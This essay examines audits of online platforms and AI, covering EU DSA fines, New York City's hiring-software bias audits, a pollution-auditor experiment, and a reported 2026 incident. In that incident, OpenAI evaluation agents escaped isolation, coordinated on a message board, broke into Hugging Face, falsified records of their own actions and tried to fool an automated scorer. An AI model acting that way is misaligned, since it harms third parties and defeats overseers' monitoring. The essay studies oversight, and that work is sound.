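Even vetted researchers are not fully adversarial auditors. They choose the question, but a regulator has to accept it, and the platform learns what data they want before supplying it. Meta's clean-up of its Ad Library shows why this advance notice matters. The risk that a platform will alter what researchers see is smaller for old records than for a live search, because the company would have to falsify the records rather than just tidy the site, and could be fined for it. Vetted researchers must also belong to a research organisation, which rules out most journalists.

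### The Commission's powers and the fine on X

The Commission can investigate a platform without the company's consent. It can demand documents and data, interview people, inspect offices and order the platform to explain its algorithms. If it suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings and may issue preliminary findings, to which the company can reply. The company can offer binding commitments to change, or the Commission can decide that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. If the company still does not comply, the Commission can add daily penalties.

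By KPMG's count at the start of 2026, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information, which led to 15 investigations. Five had reached preliminary findings, and only three had ended, two with commitments and one with a fine. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* describes one settlement, in which TikTok promised to improve the public archive of its advertisements.

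The fine was on X. On 5 December 2025 the Commission ordered it to pay €120 million on three grounds:

- X sold its blue "verified" checkmark to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were, which could mislead users.
- Its archive of advertisements lacked essential information and was hard to use.
- It obstructed researchers' access to public data, partly through terms of service that banned them from scraping it.

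Two of the three grounds therefore concerned outsiders' ability to check the platform. The evidence against X in Europe included a contract term that the American company could use to sue a researcher. X has appealed to the EU's General Court.

The decision did not cover X's handling of systemic risks, which FTI had strongly criticized. Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, reports that DSA fines totaled €870 million by early December 2026. Of that, the marketplace AliExpress was fined €550 million over illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products, and its rival Temu was fined €200 million.

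### Where the evidence came from

The paid audit cannot have been the original source of the case against X. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and set out all three grounds for the fine in preliminary findings in July 2024, months before X published FTI's report. The Commission said it had analysed internal documents, interviewed experts and worked with national regulators. The route to non-public data cannot have contributed either, because it had been open for only five weeks when the Commission fined X.

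Outsiders probably contributed, because X had obstructed researchers and anyone could read its terms or try its advertising archive. But outsiders had been complaining about X's data since 2023. The Commission added the power to obtain internal documents and impose a penalty.

Temu's case depended even less on auditors. In its preliminary findings against the company in July 2025, the Commission relied on a "mystery shopping" exercise, in which testers bought products as ordinary customers would. They found that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal goods, including unsafe baby toys. The Commission compared this with Temu's risk assessment, which had used general information about the industry instead of data about Temu's marketplace. Temu had still not published an audit report by that December.

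Mystery shopping is an adversarial audit method, and a consumer group could have bought the same toys. But the Commission could also read Temu's full risk assessment and decide that it fell short of a legal duty. The Commission went further into Temu's internal practices in a second set of preliminary findings in November 2026. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) reports two practices that shoppers would struggle to discover: Temu penalised individual shops but not the traders who ran several of them, and it often did not check product-safety test reports.

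The AliExpress case shows what the public can lose when auditors withhold an opinion. In the 2024 round, KPMG gave no opinion on how AliExpress managed systemic risks because the Commission was investigating. That investigation led to the largest DSA fine so far, and the audit gave the public no warning of it.

Paid auditors sometimes reach the same view as the Commission. FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row, and rejected its argument that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites. The Commission had been investigating Pornhub, Stripchat and two other pornography sites since May 2025. In March 2026 it preliminarily found that four adult platforms had failed to keep children out, partly because visitors could get in by declaring that they were adults, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. Stripchat's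 auditor gave it a positive conclusion on every obligation. Both auditors applied the same law, so a site's result may depend heavily on which firm it hires.

In the public record, the Commission's own inquiries supplied most of the decisive evidence in these cases, with help from people outside the companies. The recent preliminary finding on Meta's scam advertisements fits the same pattern. Paid audits may still be useful to the Commission, which receives the full reports and does not say how much it uses them. Regulators may also value an audit firm that makes a company write down its procedures.

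The Commission now intends to do more of this work itself. Scott reports that senior officials have told campaign groups to expect a smaller role in individual cases, as the Commission prepares to defend its decisions in court. That makes some sense, because a judge will ask how each piece of evidence was obtained, and the Commission can explain this most easily for evidence it gathered under its own powers.

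It is a worse plan for checking whether a fine has worked. In X's case, the people who try to use its advertising archive are best placed to say whether the archive has improved.

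## New York City's hiring law and the incentives of paid auditors

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on little besides paid audits, which in the EU are one check among several. Since July 2023, the law has required employers to commission a yearly "bias audit" of certain software they use in hiring or promotion, and to publish a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the world's first law to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The law is meant to help job seekers avoid employers with biased tools, and to use publicity to push employers and software companies towards fairer ones. But an employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups can publish the result and go on using the tool.

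### Which employers have to publish an audit

The law requires the employer to arrange the audit, although most employers lease their hiring software from another company. New York can regulate employers within its borders, but not developers based elsewhere. The employer must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result, but it chooses and pays that auditor. The auditor typically cannot see the developer's training data or the tool's inner workings. The employer then posts a summary of the audit on its website and tells candidates that it uses the tool.

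The law covers a tool only if it produces a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and the employer uses that output in one of three ways:

1. It relies on the output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other factor.
3. It lets the output overrule conclusions based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two employers lease the same program to score CVs. The first gives the score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions and gives interviews and references 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30 per cent and the other two 35 per cent each, so it doesn't. Only the employer knows these weights, and it decides for itself whether the law applies.

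### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. Many tools score people instead of selecting them, and for those auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.

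Local Law 144 sets no passing score. It does not adopt the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US federal agencies have long used. That rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so 0.60 would attract attention. Other discrimination laws still apply, so an employer that publishes a low ratio may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. Wright and colleagues point out that this gives employers a reason not to find out what their ratios are.

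The ratio also depends on where the auditor draws the line. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and men average a fifth of a standard deviation higher:

| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| Top 5% of all scores | 6.1% | 4.0% | 0.66 |

An employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent of applicants could publish the reassuring ratio of 0.85, because the city's rules require auditors to use the median score.

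Missing data can matter even more. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, but another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 45 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to the published audits that disclosed how many people had missing demographic data. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. On the milder assumption that these people had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure was 28 per cent.

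Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The law doesn't require results for age, disability or pregnancy. The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks good workers, so a program that chose candidates at random would score close to 1.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116, published by 31 organisations between July 2023 and November 2024. Of these, 53 per cent had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96 per cent of the ratios in a sample of 13 audit reports were above 0.8. The findings are compatible because a single report can contain dozens of ratios. We can't infer much about hiring software in general from either sample, since employers with poor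 results may have chosen not to publish them.

About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Auditors can also exclude data from particular periods if they disclose doing so, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

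Another 16 per cent of reports used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. For some of these reports, the auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. If an auditor draws random scores in the same way for every group, the groups' results will be nearly equal whatever the real tool does.

Some auditors found the data frustrating too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) work for Eticas, which built software to automate these audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, lists data reliability and the law's demographic categories among the problems they met.

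### Audit-washing

Companies have drawn confident conclusions from this evidence. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

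Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, writing for the German Marshall Fund, use the term "audit-washing" for this kind of false assurance, in which a company takes credit for an audit that did little to test it. They consider it most likely when there is no clear standard. In one example, Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services several times in the same period.

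Goodman and Trehu also describe a candid audit that changed little. In 2020, auditors commissioned by Facebook severely criticised its civil rights record. Facebook promised to carry out more of their proposals, but not all, and it was not obliged to carry out any. Local Law 144 also doesn't require a response to a bad audit result, and it doesn't define what result is acceptable.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

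About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers, or 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, or might give its score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have commissioned an audit and hidden the result, or posted it where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

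Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent of them use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. This gap makes widespread avoidance of the law plausible but doesn't prove it, because the law doesn't cover all such software.

Outsiders can't easily test hiring programs themselves. Anyone could buy advertisements on Facebook and see who received them, but a job applicant usually sees only an invitation or a rejection. If matched applications drew different replies, an auditor wouldn't know whether a program or a recruiter had made the choice, or how much weight the program's score carried. The published summaries are little help, because nobody can recalculate the ratios without the applicants' records.

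### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. In practice, enforcement depended on complaints, and candidates seldom know enough to file one. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action a year later.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a second-hand account from a compliance website, reports that among 32 companies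 the city had found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 instances of possible non-compliance.

The state's auditors may not have known how each company used its software either, so the problems they found are only possible ones. But the gap between 1 and 17 is strong evidence that the city missed problems it could have investigated.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI carries out many of these bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

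The department also has a new commissioner in 2026, Samuel Levine, who as an official at the Federal Trade Commission had rejected Facebook's excuse for banning the NYU researchers. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

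None of these steps changes the definition that lets employers decide whether they need an audit. However, WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power covers this law, the department could ask employers with no posted audit which tools they use and how much weight they give those tools.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Stricter enforcement might produce more audits, but employers would still choose and pay the auditors. The best evidence on whether changing that arrangement helps comes from a two-year randomised experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

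Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, well below the estimated cost of doing the work, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and took 473 factories. They left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

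1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeat visits "back-checks".
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more.

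Towards the end, the engineers also made back-checks at some factories under the old system. The factories' own auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings for one air pollutant above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors had also placed 73 per cent of readings just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed group, so the change came from the incentives and not from a better choice of auditors.

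About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed group's factories. A few very dirty factories account for part of that difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

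The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive pay for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if auditors and back-checkers began to collude.

### What would carry over to software

The conflict of interest is much the same in both industries. New York could collect a fee from employers, put it in a central fund and assign the auditors itself. Employers could then no longer choose a lenient auditor or replace a critical one as X did in Europe. Hiring software takes time to understand, so it would make sense to assign auditors for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex audits.

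Back-checks would partly work for these audits. A second team could recalculate the ratios from the same applicants' records, which would expose invented data and careless arithmetic. Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose selection rates didn't match the applicant numbers reported in the same audit. But the second team would need the employer's records and the same version of the software, which the vendor may have updated since the first audit.

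The bigger difference is that pollution has an agreed measurement. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same methods and compared the results with a legal limit. If two auditors of a hiring tool report impact ratios of 0.75 and 0.85, both may be honest, because one may have pooled data from other employers and the other may have left out a year. The city can't pay auditors for accuracy until it decides how the ratio should be calculated.

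Gujarat's reforms worked because the problem there was that auditors lied, but New York's law allows many of the weaknesses in its audits. Better incentives for auditors would do little about those weaknesses unless the city first fixed the cut-off, the data and the treatment of missing applicants.

Accurate audits alone would not give employers the same reason to improve as Gujarat's worst polluters, who risked losing their electricity. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.60 faces no penalty under Local Law 144 if it publishes the figure.

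### Accreditation and an oversight board

Raji and colleagues drew on the Gujarat experiment when they proposed a wider system for AI audits. An audit oversight board would set standards, monitor auditors and discipline those who break the rules. It could also make companies change auditors regularly and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay.

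Their model is the board that the US created to oversee financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. They cite one study finding that the board's inspections drove weaker auditors out of the market, and another finding that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it couldn't.

Raji and colleagues would rather have a professional body accredit auditors than have the government license them. Licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service, and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. Studies of accountants and dentists found little benefit. Accreditation could cover journalists and public-interest groups as well as academics and audit firms.

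Accreditation alone did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat. They already had to renew a certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports, yet they falsified readings on a large scale. The board's power to inspect auditors' work is therefore the stronger part of the proposal. Training could help too. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Auditors of hiring tools might also learn to agree more often, although very detailed standards can encourage box-ticking.

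Accreditation makes most sense for auditors who want confidential records. A city that required it for every test could stop outsiders from running tests that need only public pages or ordinary job applications.

Neither accreditation nor better pay would produce an audit from an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it. In Gujarat, too, about 30 per cent of the factories filed no report each year, usually because they said they weren't eligible, and the reforms didn't significantly change that.

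Raji et al. and Gerchick et al. both recommend a central register of audits. In New York, a register would be more useful if employers without an audit also had to file a signed statement that they use no tool the law covers. The city could check the statement against the employer's software contracts, and a recruiter who knew it was false could report it.

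## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: six days of outside investigation

Job applicants in New York at least encounter the hiring software that a bias audit covers. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model drove a cyberattack on another company, and outsiders could investigate it only on terms OpenAI accepted.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. But about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal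 data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### Who noticed the agents first

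Most of these dates come from OpenAI's report:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
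| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
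| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

OpenAI was therefore the first to see its agents misbehave, but Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI learned of its role a week after the attack ended. It says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood the message board's significance, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. OpenAI does not mention any public authority in its account of how it detected the attack and responded.

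### What a tester with public access could have known

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased model, which only a small number of OpenAI's staff used. Someone with an ordinary account couldn't have queried it.

The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version of this model had safeguards that OpenAI left off for the test. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task. The setup OpenAI uses in its products could cut that rate more than a hundredfold.

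An invented example shows how hard this would make an outside test. If a model did this in 10 per cent of runs in OpenAI's research setup but only 0.1 per cent of runs in the public product, an auditor testing the product would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, assuming the auditor could recreate the other conditions. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when it let them reason for longer, sometimes far longer than its products allow.

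The only outsider well placed to detect the attack was its victim.

### What OpenAI allowed the investigators to do

OpenAI and the three investigators agreed terms on 29 July. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, the last ending on 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models on the evidence.

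They agreed to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. It also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using improvised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

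The terms excluded:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how far the security breach extended, and whether the agents had used the board to attack other targets
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

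The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it ruled out some obvious experiments, such as giving the model a solvable task to see if it still cheated. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data and rely on what OpenAI supplied.

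OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning to 30 snippets, while the private version of the report had more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The published version opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but the investigators did see what OpenAI removed.

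### How more data changed the findings

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200. Late on the last day of the first visit, it also gave them the full contents of the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back.

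On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their evidence was. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. Its larger check then suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

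OpenAI had earlier said that a fuller set of transcripts would take too long to assemble, but it put one together for a third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators could attribute 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set. Allowing for chance, up to about 5 per cent of messages could still have come from agents outside the set, so it is fair to call the evidence nearly complete. The test did not cover messages sent elsewhere, although the investigators believe there were few.

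The extra data changed the conclusions. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. Every case they found was a small and obvious trial, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" on the last visit (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

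This is better evidence of the value of access than most comparisons between audit teams, because the same three people studied the same incident. But they also had more time and computing power with each visit, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

### Using a participant to read the evidence

Three people could not read all the transcripts in six days, because many would have filled thousands of pages each. They gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

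The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it contained serious mistakes. The model once missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the model suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it.

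Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model they used lying about the evidence, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They checked its work by hand where they could, and say that no one could have done a similar investigation in that time without AI. A model from another developer might have made different mistakes, so repeating the main analyses with one would have been a useful check.

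### Comparing the two reports

| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July onwards | April to late July |
| What it adds | How many agents took part, how they organised themselves, extracts from their reasoning, and the gaps in the evidence | The warnings that staff missed, the role of training, the attacks on OpenAI's own systems, and the planned fixes |
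| What it leaves out | Everything the terms excluded | The exact prompt, any code, and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August |

(The omissions in OpenAI's report come from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.)

The reports agree that impossible tasks helped to cause the incident. OpenAI calculated that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. The investigators could not examine that explanation because their terms excluded the origins of the behaviour.

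OpenAI and the investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and most wanted to learn how it worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined in during the busiest hour, about 60 had this as their main motive, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The exact split is doubtful because GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. The disagreement still matters because a company that thinks its agents were stealing answers might protect the answers better and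 overlook the agents' interest in deceiving the scorer.

The other disagreement is about the falsified records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts, but neither report establishes whether they do.

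OpenAI read several drafts of the outside report, requested changes and repeated some of the analysis, but the investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. Nearly everything the public knows about the warnings OpenAI missed therefore comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI also says that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the investigation did not cover that claim.

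Hugging Face's own technical account, published on 29 July, is a partial check on both because its evidence did not depend on OpenAI's records. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents had done to its own systems.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Jackson and Ford, writing for the AI newsletter *Transformer*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders and call the investigators some of the most respected people in their field. But they object that a company with strong incentives of its own "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". OpenAI will also decide what to do about the findings and whether to invite anyone next time.

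A company can influence a report without censoring it. METR relies on companies' goodwill for access, and Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but readers cannot tell which ones.

The investigators nevertheless stand by their conclusions. They describe OpenAI as forthcoming, and point out that it brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way and gave them unredacted transcripts. It also invited them back twice after they reported gaps in the evidence. They had more time and computing power on the second visit, and received the missing transcripts on the third. OpenAI could have stopped after the first draft, which suggests that it wanted more than a favourable report.

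That is good evidence that OpenAI cooperated, but it also shows how much depended on its choice. If OpenAI had stopped cooperating after the second visit, the public would have had a report based on less than a third of the activity, with no mention of the falsified records. Cotra similarly wrote that the public should not have to rely on companies to volunteer for this sort of scrutiny.

The published findings deserve some weight, particularly where they differ from OpenAI's own account. But the investigation was only partly independent. The investigators chose their methods and reached their own conclusions, while OpenAI controlled the dates, the evidence and the final cuts to the report.

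### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Its preamble calls timely reporting "essential" for keeping the authorities informed of emerging risks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). But the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

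The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). An actual catastrophe also counts, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the attack. Goyal and colleagues add that the law's wording on catastrophic risk concerns what a model does outside an evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated.

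A wider definition might not have helped Hugging Face. Developers have 15 days to report an incident unless someone is in imminent danger. If the law had covered the takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

The public might not have seen it either. CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot obtain these reports through public records requests, and that even the versions for legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. The law does cover unreleased models by requiring developers to regularly send the state their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

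Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that California still needs to secure better information on serious incidents, among other things.

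### What an accident investigator could have done

After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does not need an invitation from the airline or the manufacturer. An AI investigator with similar powers would have had a much stronger position than METR and Redwood did:

| | METR and Redwood | The NTSB after a plane crash |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI | The board decides |
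| Documents and data | What OpenAI supplied | The board can inspect records and issue subpoenas |
| Witnesses | Staff who agreed to talk | The board can compel testimony |
| Physical or technical tests | No access to the main model | The board can examine and test the aircraft and its parts |
| Trade secrets | OpenAI could remove them | The board can publish them if safety requires it, after hearing the company's objections |
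| Recommendations | Fixes were out of scope | The board makes recommendations, but cannot force anyone to adopt them |

The NTSB still needs manufacturers and airlines to supply technical experts, but they don't write the board's analysis. Someone investigating an AI incident would similarly need OpenAI's staff to explain how the company's systems and records worked.

Speed would be a problem, since a full NTSB investigation often takes more than a year and AI companies release new models every few months. The board usually publishes preliminary facts within about 30 days, which would suit AI incidents better. An official body would also need enough computing power to analyse evidence on this scale, and preferably a choice of AI models.

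An investigator with those powers could have started in May instead of late June. They could also have questioned the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June, and asked who approved the restart on 7 July, two days after OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its systems.

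## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The team that investigated the July attack spent six days at OpenAI's offices. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to host outside evaluators for weeks or months and to show them models, training records and internal documents that no adversarial auditor could obtain. In return, the evaluators accepted limits on what they could publish and, at OpenAI, on which employees they could question freely.

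Earlier evaluators had mostly tested models that were nearly finished. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but testers often had little time. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, and compared it with other recent OpenAI models.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo explained why such tests miss so much. A model may do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it, as happened in July. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to a warning, and an evaluator can't learn those by questioning a model. Apollo concluded that evaluators need the same access as employees. It had an interest in that conclusion because it wants to do this work itself, but the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed in May and June are good examples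 of the problem it described.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR had already tried a lighter version of this between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* considers whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it robust against serious attempts to stop it.

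The pilot had four stages:

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
3. METR wrote one public report about the industry.
4. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for approval.

No company could veto the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit its reports for approval. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without readers ever knowing that it had taken part, for example because it disliked its private report.

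Suppose ten companies join such a pilot, four of them have serious problems, and two of those four leave. The public report would then describe eight companies, 25 per cent of them with serious problems, compared with 40 per cent of the original ten. Four companies stayed to the end of METR's pilot, but outsiders can't tell whether any others joined and left.

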